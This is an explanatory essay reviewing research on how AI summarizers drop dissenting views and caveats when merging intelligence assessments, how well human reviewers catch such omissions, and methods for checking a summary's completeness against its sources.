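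Raw reporting has no certainty field to lock. A source's doubt may lie in a pause, a "he thought" or a detail that does not fit. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small, older model summarize the transcripts of 74 Japanese health videos, 64 of them misleading. A second model, asked which videos were misleading, missed one when it read the full transcripts and 32 when it read the summaries. The summaries contained fewer tentative words but also fewer certain ones, so they had not simply become more certain. They had also lost much of the emotional and conversational language. For the twelfth report, the safest course is to attach the officer's own sentences about how the source learned of the orders, so that an analyst can read them beside the model's version.

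## Experiments on what happens to dissenting views when sources are merged

A model that shortens one assessment only has to preserve the judgments in it, but a model that merges several agencies' assessments must also identify where the agencies disagree, determine whether the disagreement matters, and report who holds which view. It can fail at all three and still write a fluent paragraph in which every sentence has support in at least one source.

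A smooth summary can hide disagreement, because readers expect a summary to be coherent even when its sources conflict. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue that language models tend to average out disagreement, let the majority dominate and convey a consensus that does not exist. In the film reviews they used, critics took opposite views of at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing, for about 40 percent of the films, by a model's count. Every opinion was in the input, so any loss happened when the summarizing model combined them.

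### Noticing that sources disagree

Models detect contradictions well when that is their only task. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares a claim with each source document separately and marks it as disputed if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. In 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 90 percent of the disputed claims and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the others. Summarizers usually receive all the documents at once, which the researchers warn is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

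The researchers then had three models write short reports from 100 sets of web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Between 51 and 54 percent of the claims in the reports were disputed. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered that share by only one or two percentage points. A longer list of rules did no better overall, and it raised the share for Qwen3 32B to 56 percent.

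The models may have hidden fewer than half of the conflicts. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the program can count both claims as disputed, even though a reader would learn who disagrees. A good intelligence summary might therefore score badly. The longer rules called for this kind of attribution, so the score may also understate how much they helped.

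Another test measures how much of a disagreement a reader could recover from the summary. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles that answered certain questions differently. When GPT-4o summarized the articles in one step, its summaries answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 24 to 48 percent for three other models. GPT-4o best covered the articles that came first in its input, and Llama 3.1 those that came last. If agencies' drafts were merged the same way, their order could affect which dissenting views survived.

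Coverage improved when the researchers split the work into steps. A model listed each article's key points, a statistical method picked a varied set of them, and the model wrote the summary from that set. Claude 3 Sonnet's coverage rose from 48 to 59 percent, but GPT-4o's rose only from 55 to 58 percent. These models are old, and current ones probably cover more.

*MODS* (2025) describes a design in which a separate model speaks for each document and another model moderates. The design's short summaries cited 81 percent of the documents, compared with 45 percent when one model read everything in a single pass. Citing a document is easier than representing its view fairly, so the gain for dissenting views could be smaller.

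### Views that few people hold

AI summaries represent minority opinions less well than common ones, even when the model is given all of them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes life. They asked each person whether most Americans would see the matter differently. Eighteen models summarized the opinions, and another model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion from 0 to 1.

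People who considered themselves a minority got lower scores from every summarizer. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002. The tariff gap is small in absolute terms, but it is larger than the 0.07 difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models.

The researchers also looked for people who held a common position for an unusual reason, such as a supporter of tariffs who thought they would restart conversations about race. These people's opinions scored lower too, by 0.03 on tariffs. Agencies can also agree for different reasons, as the Energy Department and the CIA did in 2002 about Iraq's nuclear program, so a joint judgment could lose the less common reasoning in the same way.

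These results are limited because the scoring model agreed only moderately with individual human raters (a correlation of about 0.48) and the researchers had no human-written summaries for comparison. Public comments also differ from agency assessments. A summarizer can reasonably drop a view held by three people in a thousand, but a view held by only one agency may come from the one that knows the subject best.

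### Different models keep different parts

Even one document can contain evidence for opposite conclusions. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether summarizing such documents changes the conclusion a model draws. They used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss results and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, all from 100 of the largest American companies. Models cut each text to about 4 percent of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad.

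Summaries by GPT-5.4 mini changed the judgment for 31.5 percent of the filings. Rereading the full filing changed it for 7 percent, so most of the changes came from the summaries. Qualifying facts, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but 9 percent of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing qualifiers back, the original judgment returned in 37 percent of the changed cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of random or routine facts.

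The researchers compared four summarizing models and found that pairs of them led to the same judgment about 75 percent of the time on average. Some made companies look better than the filings did, and others made them look worse. If an intelligence agency switched to another supplier's model, a leader might therefore get a gloomier account of the same assessments. Even with 40 bullet points, summaries changed judgments much more often than rereading did. But models made all the judgments, so the experiment does not show how often summaries would change a human reader's mind.

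### What models lose when they discuss

Some designs have several models discuss a question before one of them reports. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called DelibTrace to track which facts remain after the discussion. They used 710 personal disputes that had divided human judges, taken from an online forum, and 1,044 news topics. GPT-5 split the background of each case into single facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change a reader's judgment. Each model in the discussion received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The models then exchanged views for three rounds, all together, in a tree or in a chain.

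The researchers checked which critical facts at least one participant still mentioned at the end. The ranges below cover the three ways of arranging the discussion:

| Model | Critical facts lost, personal disputes | Critical facts lost, news topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54–65% | 68–73% |
| Gemini 3 | about 23% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22–23% | 28–30% |

The paper's headline loss of up to 72 percent is its worst case. It applies to GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, discussing news for three rounds in a tree or a chain. The newer models lost between a fifth and two-fifths, which would still be serious in an intelligence brief.

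Exchanging views caused much of the loss. Copies of GPT-4.1 lost 19 percent of the critical facts about news topics over three rounds without seeing each other's answers, and 68 percent when they all talked to one another. The surviving facts were more general than the lost ones. GPT-5 judged that the facts at least one participant still mentioned gave a misleading picture of 58 percent of the topics.

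The participants' positions also converged, often on the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly. The majority matched that answer in 59 to 76 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling the models to be stubborn kept their positions apart but barely changed how many facts survived, so a dissenting vote could last through a discussion while the reasons for it were lost.

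DelibTrace measures discussion, and a model that merges finished assessments in one step might lose less information. The choice of critical facts is also partly subjective. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5's choices about 77 percent of the time and only moderately with each other.

### How people compare

Human writers have an advantage on ordinary summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank one human summary and five by models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing who wrote which. The human summary beat each model 66 to 90 percent of the time. Raters found the human summaries more informative and faithful, although GPT and Claude read more smoothly. Model summaries also followed the source's order more closely, while merging requires a writer to combine what different documents contain on the same point. One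 of the five collections tested was the set of ten-article news stories, but the raters did not score how the summaries treated disagreement.

Models seem to outperform people in an experiment on chains of summarizers. In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) had five people in turn cut a paragraph to 50 or 60 words, each seeing only the previous version, and had models do the same. A program then estimated the probability that the final summary followed logically from the original. The average was 0.46 for human chains and 0.66 to 0.82 for model chains. Mixed chains scored about 0.80 when a person went first and 0.82 when a model did.

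The mixed chains had two writers instead of five, so they had fewer chances to go wrong. The paper's conclusion that chains of models drifted most also contradicts its results. The score is a poor guide to lost dissents because a summary can score well by leaving out everything the agencies dispute. For example, "Troops are near the border" follows logically from any version of the border assessment.

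### Three ways to lose the border dissent

Suppose four agencies put the chance of an exercise at 70 percent, and a fifth puts it at 30 percent because it trusts the human source who reported orders to attack.

The summary may leave out the dissent. If a model writes "The troops are likely conducting an exercise", the leader may assume that everyone agrees. An editor who checked that wording against the average of the five estimates would find nothing wrong, because the average is 62 percent, which is still "likely".

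A dissent may also shrink to "some analysts disagree", much as the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate reported the dispute over aluminum tubes. The leader then learns that there is a dispute, but not which agency disagrees, how strongly or why. If the dissenting agency runs the source, the leader has good reason to call it, but wouldn't know which agency to call.

The model may instead give the two positions equal weight and write that there is "a roughly even chance" of an exercise, which no agency believes. The agencies disagree mainly about whether to trust one man, and another meeting with him might settle it. A forecaster could defend the middle figure, since combined estimates are often more accurate than single ones, but it makes a question that collectors could investigate look like general uncertainty.

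The remedy that Aghaebe and colleagues propose illustrates the third failure. Their program records each critic's opinion of each aspect of a film, then calculates the overall position that conflicts least with all the critics, and the language model only puts that position into words. This made the results more consistent across models, including weak ones. But if the program adds up the conflicts on a yes-or-no question, it will pick the majority's answer, and if the critics are evenly split, it will average the two sides. The list of who thinks what would be more useful to a leader than the calculated position.

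### Keeping each agency's own words

Software can avoid these failures by not merging the disputed part. It would print the majority's judgment and, directly below it, the dissenting agency's name and original sentence. In the border case, that sentence might be "An attack is likely, because a source with a good record reports orders to attack." This extends locking from the likelihood phrase to the whole view.

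Lee and colleagues found some support for leaving text intact. They had a model compare two candidate summaries with the source and choose the better one. In early trials the model could also edit the candidates, but its edits tended to break the context that the summaries had preserved, so the researchers limited it to choosing. The chosen summaries changed the judgment for 19.5 percent of filings, down from 31.5 percent. When one model was instructed to keep caveats and comparisons, the rate was 21.2 percent, which was not significantly different from 19.5 percent. Both rates are about three times the rate for rereading. The candidates were still machine summaries, so copying an agency's own sentence should lose less, though nobody appears to have tested this.

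*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines methods for selecting a few of people's own statements instead of rewriting them. Some of these methods guarantee a place to any opinion with enough supporters, and the standard threshold is the number of participants divided by the number of places. With 18 agencies and three places, a view would need the support of six agencies, so a lone dissenter would have no protection. An intelligence brief would need a different rule, such as printing every dissent that an agency formally registers.

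A rule that lets an agency put its own dissenting sentence in front of a president may lead agencies to dissent more often, and a leader who sees three dissents under every item may stop reading them. A word limit would help, as would requiring each dissent to name its evidence. The rule would also not help an agency that gave up its objection during drafting or never saw the draft.

### Using several models

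Running several models helps when they make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues merged the summaries of two models, which cut the share of changed judgments from 31.5 to 25.6 percent. Telling a single model to keep the caveats reduced the share more.

Wan and colleagues compared a group of three GPT models with a group that mixed GPT, Gemini and Qwen. The mixed group kept 60 percent of the critical facts about news topics, and the GPT group kept 36 percent. The mixed group may have done better because Gemini and Qwen keep more facts than GPT, and variety itself may have added little. When every participant used the same model and all of them talked together, Gemini groups kept 65 percent, Qwen groups 72 percent and GPT-4.1 groups 32 percent. These figures average 56 percent, close to the mixed group's 60.

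Models from different companies can also share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same text. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that people sent to American regulators with comments that models wrote on behalf of groups such as labor unions. The models' comments relied on procedure and economics whichever group they represented. Sixty percent of their claims were procedural, compared with 16 percent of people's claims, and they almost never drew on experience. The study did not test summarizing, but the researchers expect that a summarizer with the same habit would give a regulator only what a typical lawyer would have written.

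A second model catches fewer missed dissents when it shares the first model's weaknesses. If two models each miss a dissent 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 1 percent of the time. If half of each model's misses come from a cause that affects both, they will miss it together at least 5 percent of the time. Adding a third model with the same weakness would not lower that minimum. For registered dissents, a simple program could do better by checking whether the summary contains each dissenting agency's name and sentence.

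### Whether leaders read dissents

None of these experiments tested whether leaders pay attention to a dissent they see. Past examples are discouraging. George W. Bush argued for war without mentioning the State Department's dissent, and in 2025 Marco Rubio used a dissent to support the view he preferred.

A dissent can be useful even if the leader skips it, because aides and other recipients may read it and raise the point, and a later inquiry can establish what the leader had in front of him. Placement may also matter. In the 2002 key judgments, it varied from right beside the disputed claim to a box at the end. Researchers could test its effect without secret material by giving former officials the same invented item with the dissent in the opening lines, in a footnote or missing. They could then ask the officials what the agencies believed and what they would do next.

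### Agencies with different secret sources

In all the public tests, researchers have the evidence for each view and can check whether a summary kept it. But an agency's dissent may depend on a source that the other agencies are not allowed to know about. The merging system may then receive the dissenting agency's conclusion without the reason for it. In that case it cannot judge whether the disagreement matters, and a model that looks for support in the available documents will find mostly reports that favor the other agencies' view.

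DelibTrace comes closest to this situation because each model starts with different facts. But the models were free to share all their facts, and agencies often are not. A system with access to every agency's files could compare the evidence, but its summary might then expose a source to readers not cleared to know about it. Without that access, it could report only that the fifth agency disagrees and that its reasons are in a restricted annex.

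Public texts also cannot show how often two agencies unknowingly rely on the same source. When they do, a summary could quote both agencies accurately and still present one source's claim as two independent views.

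## Studies of analysts and editors who review AI drafts

Officials have promised that people will check what AI writes, so reviewers may be the last people able to restore a dropped caveat or dissent. No trial with working intelligence analysts appears to be public. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* covers no paper that measured whether people make better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors, military cadets and financial analysts who worked with AI output, and from a British study of how officials react to it.

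### Why a missing sentence is hard to catch

A reviewer usually reads the draft, looks up doubtful claims, corrects the wording and approves the result, all of which starts from what is on the page. If a draft says 40,000 troops are at the border, the reviewer can look up the number. But to notice that the draft omits a human-source report on the commanders' orders, the reviewer must already have read that report or know the subject well enough to ask what human sources are reporting about those orders.

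One system in the review of open-source tools cited its sources with 96 percent accuracy. But citations, like the annotations in the CIA's Osiris summaries, lead only to sources that the draft used.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. An analyst makes the first kind of error by repeating a troop figure the AI invented, and the second by never asking about a human source because the draft does not mention him.

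### Doctors and AI-written messages

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-written replies to patients. Each doctor handled 18 drafts, and four of them contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
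- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic reply about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, only one dealt with all four, and 35 to 45 percent sent the faulty drafts without any edit. If three such reviewers read the same draft and made unrelated mistakes, all three would miss a given error about 30 percent of the time.

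The replies about the blood clot and the sick child come closest to an omission in an intelligence brief, because the danger signs were there but the reply left out what they meant. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the error in the reply about the child, and at least 13 missed each of the other errors. That gap of at most two doctors is too small to show that omissions are harder to catch. All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the simulation also cannot show how many would have missed the child's illness without one.

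The doctors checked each draft against one short message from a patient. An intelligence reviewer may have to check a draft based on hundreds of reports, and so could well miss a larger share of omissions. But intelligence drafts normally pass through several reviewers, and the doctors worked alone.

Nineteen of the 20 doctors called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspected that the 14 sound drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. A 2016 review supports this explanation, as it found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

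Despite that finding, a more accurate tool can still be safer for an agency. Suppose one tool makes a serious error in 20 of every 100 drafts, and its reviewers stay alert but miss half of them, so ten get through. A better tool makes a serious error in only two of every 100, but its reviewers have stopped expecting errors and miss nine-tenths of them, so about two get through. The second tool's reviewers catch almost nothing, so a leader who is reassured by their approval is relying on the tool.

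People can also stop reviewing altogether. In an experiment described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants looked for faults in generative AI systems and could have another AI tool draft their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 reports without changing a word. Reports written with AI help had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 without it. One participant recalled, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." The unedited reports may still have been good, since the number of edits does not show how many were wrong. But people who have not thought about a subject are less likely to notice what a report leaves out, and a longer report makes it look as though they have thought about it.

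### Cadets and aircraft

The main experiments on automation bias in national security concern advice about a decision, not the review of a draft. For the earlier one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The fieldwork was done in 2022, before the current drafting tools existed.

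A follow-up used future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the 2022 survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from its wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which might be wrong, and could change their answer. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice:

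| Result with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was human or a machine made little difference. Analysts should treat a drafting tool in roughly the same way, giving more weight to how well it has been tested than to the fact that it is a machine.

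The last row of the table is probably much weaker evidence than it looks for the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 AI trials in all. The reported total is 516, so the 44.4 percent seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

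The experiment has other limits. Besides having military training, the cadets knew more about AI than the public and did better in the practice rounds, and the two surveys were three years apart. The researchers also could not test errors of omission, because participants always received a prompt before they could correct anything. The result is encouraging about how trained people handle a wrong answer in front of them, but it does not extend to missing information.

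### What British officials trusted

The fullest study of how senior officials react to AI-based findings comes from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the British government, commissioned the study with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and assessment staff. They then gave 16 senior officials a simulated election security crisis that included invented results from a plausible AI classification system.

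The officials examined the AI findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted the system more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They wanted confirmation from sources that did not depend on AI, and a technical expert in the room to answer questions. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could explain. They were willing to use an AI finding to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

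Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, and parts of it excluded those without it. One participant admitted knowing so little about AI that making a decision felt impossible. In a real crisis, such an official might defer to whoever sounded most knowledgeable.

This caution would protect a leader only if the leader knew that AI was involved. The officials in the exercise knew because the exercise was about an AI system. When a model has sorted the incoming reports or drafted a paragraph, the product may look like any other, and readers would give it their usual trust. Participants in the study generally thought that final products need say no more than that AI was used, and Hughes and colleagues argue that minor uses need no label at all. Their concern about overloading readers is reasonable, and one interviewee worried that details about a tool could make decision-makers give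 it too much weight. But a use that seems minor to the drafter, such as choosing which reports to open, could greatly affect which information reaches the reader.

Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to simplify technical information as it moves toward the leader. Analysts would start with several measures of a model, including error rates, precision and recall. They would reduce these to two, accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single "statistical confidence" rating that guides how they word likelihood and confidence. A busy reader could not use much more than that. But the first reduction would drop recall, the measure that reveals omissions, and a model can have high accuracy and still omit things.

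The study ended with six recommendations:

- guidance on how to express AI-related uncertainty, and on when to tell decision-makers that AI was used
- plain assessments, with technical detail available on request
- a review of what training analysts need
- basic briefings on AI for decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings
- formal accreditation of the AI systems used in assessment

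The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study in a joint foreword, and the UK government publicized its finding that officials needed more guidance. It is unclear what the agencies have done since. The government published common standards for analysts in March 2025, but that does not establish that anyone adopted the study's recommendations. The standards are high-level, and individual organizations may expand on them, so internal documents could contain detailed rules on AI.

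The officials knew that researchers were watching them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Their attitudes may also have changed since then. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became part of daily life. If that has happened, officials may now trust AI findings more because they use chatbots at home, rather than because anyone has shown that the agencies' tools work.

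### Time pressure and lost mentoring

A June 2026 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, makes a broader argument about how drafting tools affect analysts. It presents no experiment or survey of its own, so its claims are predictions.

According to the article, an analyst who is short of time or overloaded may accept AI-written content uncritically. The analyst then judges a machine's interpretation instead of working out what the evidence means. Analysts may also give the text too much weight because it sounds confident. A model that suggests how to frame a problem influences which answers the analyst considers, even before there is a draft to review. In the border case, an analyst who asks for "an assessment of the exercise" and receives a good one may never check whether it is an exercise.

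The studies of doctors and auditors are consistent with the point about uncritical acceptance, but neither varied the time available, so neither shows that time pressure was the cause.

AI drafting could also weaken review over a longer period by reducing mentoring. Junior analysts learn judgment by drafting, having a senior colleague criticize the draft, and trying again. If a model produces an acceptable draft, much of that exchange may disappear. This would particularly affect reviewers' ability to notice omissions, since they need to know what belongs in a report, and analysts learn much of that by working through reports themselves. Today's reviewers learned the job before the tools arrived, so a trial with them could give a better result than the same trial in ten years.

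A junior analyst who spends less time formatting and summarizing could spend more of it with a mentor or with the sources, and could use a model to argue against a draft before anyone else sees it. Whether this happens depends on how managers use the hours saved. The article recommends marking which parts of a product AI contributed, recording the prompts, using more than one model, and examining afterward whether AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. Marking AI contributions would also help a mentor see which parts of the reasoning are the junior analyst's own.

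### The case for machine help

Supporters of AI drafting can fairly point out that analysts with deadlines do not read everything either. Participants in the CETaS study said that time pressure already limits an assessment to the sources that seem most relevant, and they wanted AI to let them consider more. Hughes and colleagues go further, arguing that an agency that ignores available tools may breach the British standard requiring comprehensive coverage. An AI draft with a few omissions could still draw on more of the evidence than a hurried analyst's own work.

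Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that AI support with tasks such as transcription and research could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year, or roughly one working day in five. In the doctors' simulation, 16 of the 20 agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

There is less evidence that reviewing a draft saves time overall. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and measured how closely AI drafts matched what the doctors would have written. The drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, adds that the drafts ran too long, skipped follow-up questions,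 and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. The extra editing is inferred from differences between texts, but it suggests that the doctors in the simulation may have found the drafts quick to handle partly because they missed most of the errors.

More information can make judgments worse as well. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after the financial data company FactSet introduced an AI platform. Forecasts by a machine-learning model showed no significant decline, and the information in the analysts' reports was as valuable as before. The researchers conclude that the platform gave analysts more information than they could process. Errors in the drafts or inadequate checking by analysts could also explain the result. Agencies that make summaries longer to fix omissions may risk making their readers' judgments worse.

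The case for consistency rests on older research cited by Hughes and colleagues, decades of studies from medicine to psychology in which statistical tools reliably improved people's decisions. These tools typically combine the same few measurements in the same way each time. A language model that drafts an assessment has far more freedom and may select different evidence from one draft to the next. It could offer similar consistency in a narrower job, such as checking every draft against the same ten questions.

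Rejecting good machine advice can be deadly. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided it was not and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

### Reading first, judging first and planting errors

Whether reviewers help probably depends on what the agency has them do before they approve a draft. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias research in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. The machine's explanations could backfire when they were too simple or too demanding. An interviewee in the CETaS study wanted agencies to put "meaningful bumps in the road" to make people stop and question the output.

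Three such routines would work differently. No experiment appears to have compared them, so the table sets out what each should do in principle:

| Routine | What it can catch | What it will miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the sources before the draft | Omitted reports, dropped caveats and dissents | Reports that triage discarded | Much of the time that the draft saved |
| Writing key judgments before seeing the draft | A missing or different conclusion | Details that would not change the conclusion | Analysts may defend their first answer |
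| Planting test errors in drafts | Reviewers who have stopped checking | Errors unlike the planted ones | Software to remove every planted error |

Reading the sources first is the most direct protection. A reviewer who has read all twelve border reports will probably notice that the draft omits the order to attack. Reading twelve reports might take an hour, but a thousand would take weeks, and Hughes and colleagues point out that checking everything by hand would cancel the gain in speed. A reviewer with a large pile could read only the reports most relevant to the question, but should not let the drafting model choose them, because a model that overlooked a report when writing may overlook it again. Software that compares a draft with its sources could also direct the reviewer to likely gaps.

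Writing down one's own judgments before opening the AI draft takes less time. An analyst might write "likely an exercise, low confidence, one source reports orders to attack". If the draft mentions only the exercise, the analyst can see the omission at once. This routine guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, but the analyst may instead cling to their own first answer when it is wrong. In the aircraft experiment, all participants committed to an answer before they received advice, and the cadets seldom switched to a wrong one. This result fits the idea that committing first helps, but the experiment cannot show it because no group saw the advice first. The routine would also fail if the analyst formed the judgment from an AI summary of the same reports. Requiring analysts to name the report that settles any disagreement with the draft could limit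 stubbornness.

An agency could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Software could delete a caveat or a dissent from some drafts, record whether the reviewer noticed, and restore the text before the draft moved on. If a reviewer received one such draft a week for a year and caught half of the deletions, the agency could estimate that reviewer's catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. For the combined rate of a team of 20 reviewers, the margin would shrink to about 3 points. The agency could also plant false sentences at the same rate to learn how much harder omissions are to catch, which the doctors' simulation was too small to show.

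Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would know that some drafts were faulty. Frequent errors alone are not enough, since the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors even though more than one draft in five contained one. Telling reviewers afterward what they had missed could work better.

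## Methods for checking a summary's completeness against its sources

An agency can check a summary's faithfulness by looking for support in the sources for everything it says. To check completeness, the agency starts from the sources and looks for anything important that the summary leaves out. If a summary of twelve border reports says only "Troops are near the border," it is faithful to them but omits nearly everything a leader needs to know.

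### Why faithfulness is easier to test

A faithfulness check compares the claims in a summary with its sources, so it has a short, fixed list to work through. In the usual automated version, which *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) applies to questions about AI policy, a language model splits the answer into claims and calculates the share that the source text supports. A completeness check has to go through sources that may be hundreds of times longer than the summary and decide what matters in them before looking for it in the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify", meaning that the summary has no passage to check.

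Most research has targeted invented claims, according to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented claims.

An answer can get a high faithfulness score while omitting most of the required information. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), the search system with the highest faithfulness score, 0.975 out of 1, recalled only 3 percent of the required information. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model that received no source text scored 0.978, because the scoring software looked only for contradictions and there was no text to contradict. If a vendor reports that its summaries are 97 percent faithful, an agency still can't tell how much they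 leave out.

### Splitting the sources into claims

The usual way to test completeness is to split the sources into individual claims, give each claim a weight, and check whether the summary contains it. Suppose the twelve border reports yield 40 claims. Analysts mark four as critical: the size of the force, the fuel moving forward, the field hospital moving forward, and the human source's report that commanders have orders to attack. A model's summary contains 16 of the 40 claims, including every critical one except the reported order to attack. It scores 40 percent overall and 75 percent on critical claims.

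The 40 percent is not a fault, since a summary has to leave out some of the 40 claims. A summary that kept the order and dropped the field hospital would also score 75 percent, so an official who saw only the two percentages could not tell the summaries apart.

Combining the weights into one score can make this worse. The table compares the 16-claim summary with a shorter one that has all four critical claims and three others:

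| Summary | Critical claims kept | Score if a critical claim counts 5 times as much | Score if it counts 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 claims, without the order to attack | 3 of 4 | 50% | 57% |
| 7 claims, with the order to attack | 4 of 4 | 41% | 57% |

The shorter summary scores higher only if a critical claim counts more than ten times as much as an ordinary one. A checker should therefore list the missing critical claims as well as report a score.

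The list of claims also depends on which model makes it. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), one model found an average of 14 claims per article and another found 22 in the same articles. A model that finds fewer, broader claims may give the same summary a higher score, so an agency should compare scores only when the same model made the lists. Models also rated their own summaries higher than other models did, which is a reason to have one company's model check another's.

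Matching a claim to a summary takes judgment too. If the summary mentions "supplies moving forward", people could disagree about whether it covers the fuel. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians decide whether a hospital summary reflected each of 300 sentences from patients' notes. The clinicians agreed on 81 percent of the sentences, and their agreement score was 0.65. GPT-5 mini scored 0.45 with one clinician and 0.41 with the other. Both clinicians disagreed with the model in 58 cases, but a third reviewer sided with the model in 26 of them, so some of its apparent errors were debatable. An older system, *FineSurE* (2024), scored 0.65 against human labels when matching key facts to summaries.

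Claim lists can include disagreements as well as facts. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) proposes measures meant to catch answers that present only one side of conflicting evidence. For the border assessment, "one agency gives the human source more weight" would be a separate claim, and a summary that merged the agencies' views and omitted that claim would lose a point.

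### How well automated checkers find omissions

Automated checkers are better at ranking systems than at judging a single summary. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) tested software that lists the facts a good answer needs and marks which of them each answer contains. The software ranked competing systems much as human assessors did. That would help an agency choose between two products, but a leader needs to know whether today's summary is missing something. Long sources are also harder to check. In *CREAM* (2024), models' completeness scores matched people's well for short news articles but poorly for long meetings.

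*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI judges notice omissions. The researchers checked notes of medical consultations against the transcripts and corrected them, then removed, added or altered one fact in a note. AI judges compared each note with its transcript. Eight versions of a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50 to 63 percent of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50 percent.

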